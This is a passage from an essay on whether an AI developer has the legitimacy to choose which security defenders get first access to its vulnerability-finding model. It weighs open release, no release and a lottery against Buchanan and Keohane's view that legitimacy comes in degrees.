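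Urgency only partly answers the skeptic's objection. A passerby may break a car window to rescue a child, but that doesn't give them the right to decide who drives the car. The skeptic might conclude that a developer should release its model to everyone or to no one.

Releasing a model to no one or to everyone also decides who has access. If Anthropic had released Mythos Preview to no one, it would have been the only defender with the model, and attackers might have got a comparable one from another developer before anyone had patched the main operating systems. If Anthropic had released it to everyone, attackers would have had it on the first day, and the defenders with the largest security teams would have gained the most. In 2012 there was no system for choosing who received the flu findings, so the only practical way to get them to health officials was open publication, which gave them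 to everyone else too.

A lottery would prevent favoritism, but someone would have to decide who could enter. It would also give a small retailer the same chance as the maker of an operating system.

Somebody must choose which defenders get access first, but that doesn't give whoever holds the model the right to choose. For Buchanan and Keohane, however, legitimacy is a matter of degree, so an institution that fails some tests may still have a weak claim. A weak claim justifies only limited powers. It might let a developer decide who goes first for a few months, with published reasons, but not shut a defender out indefinitely or be the only judge of complaints about its choices.
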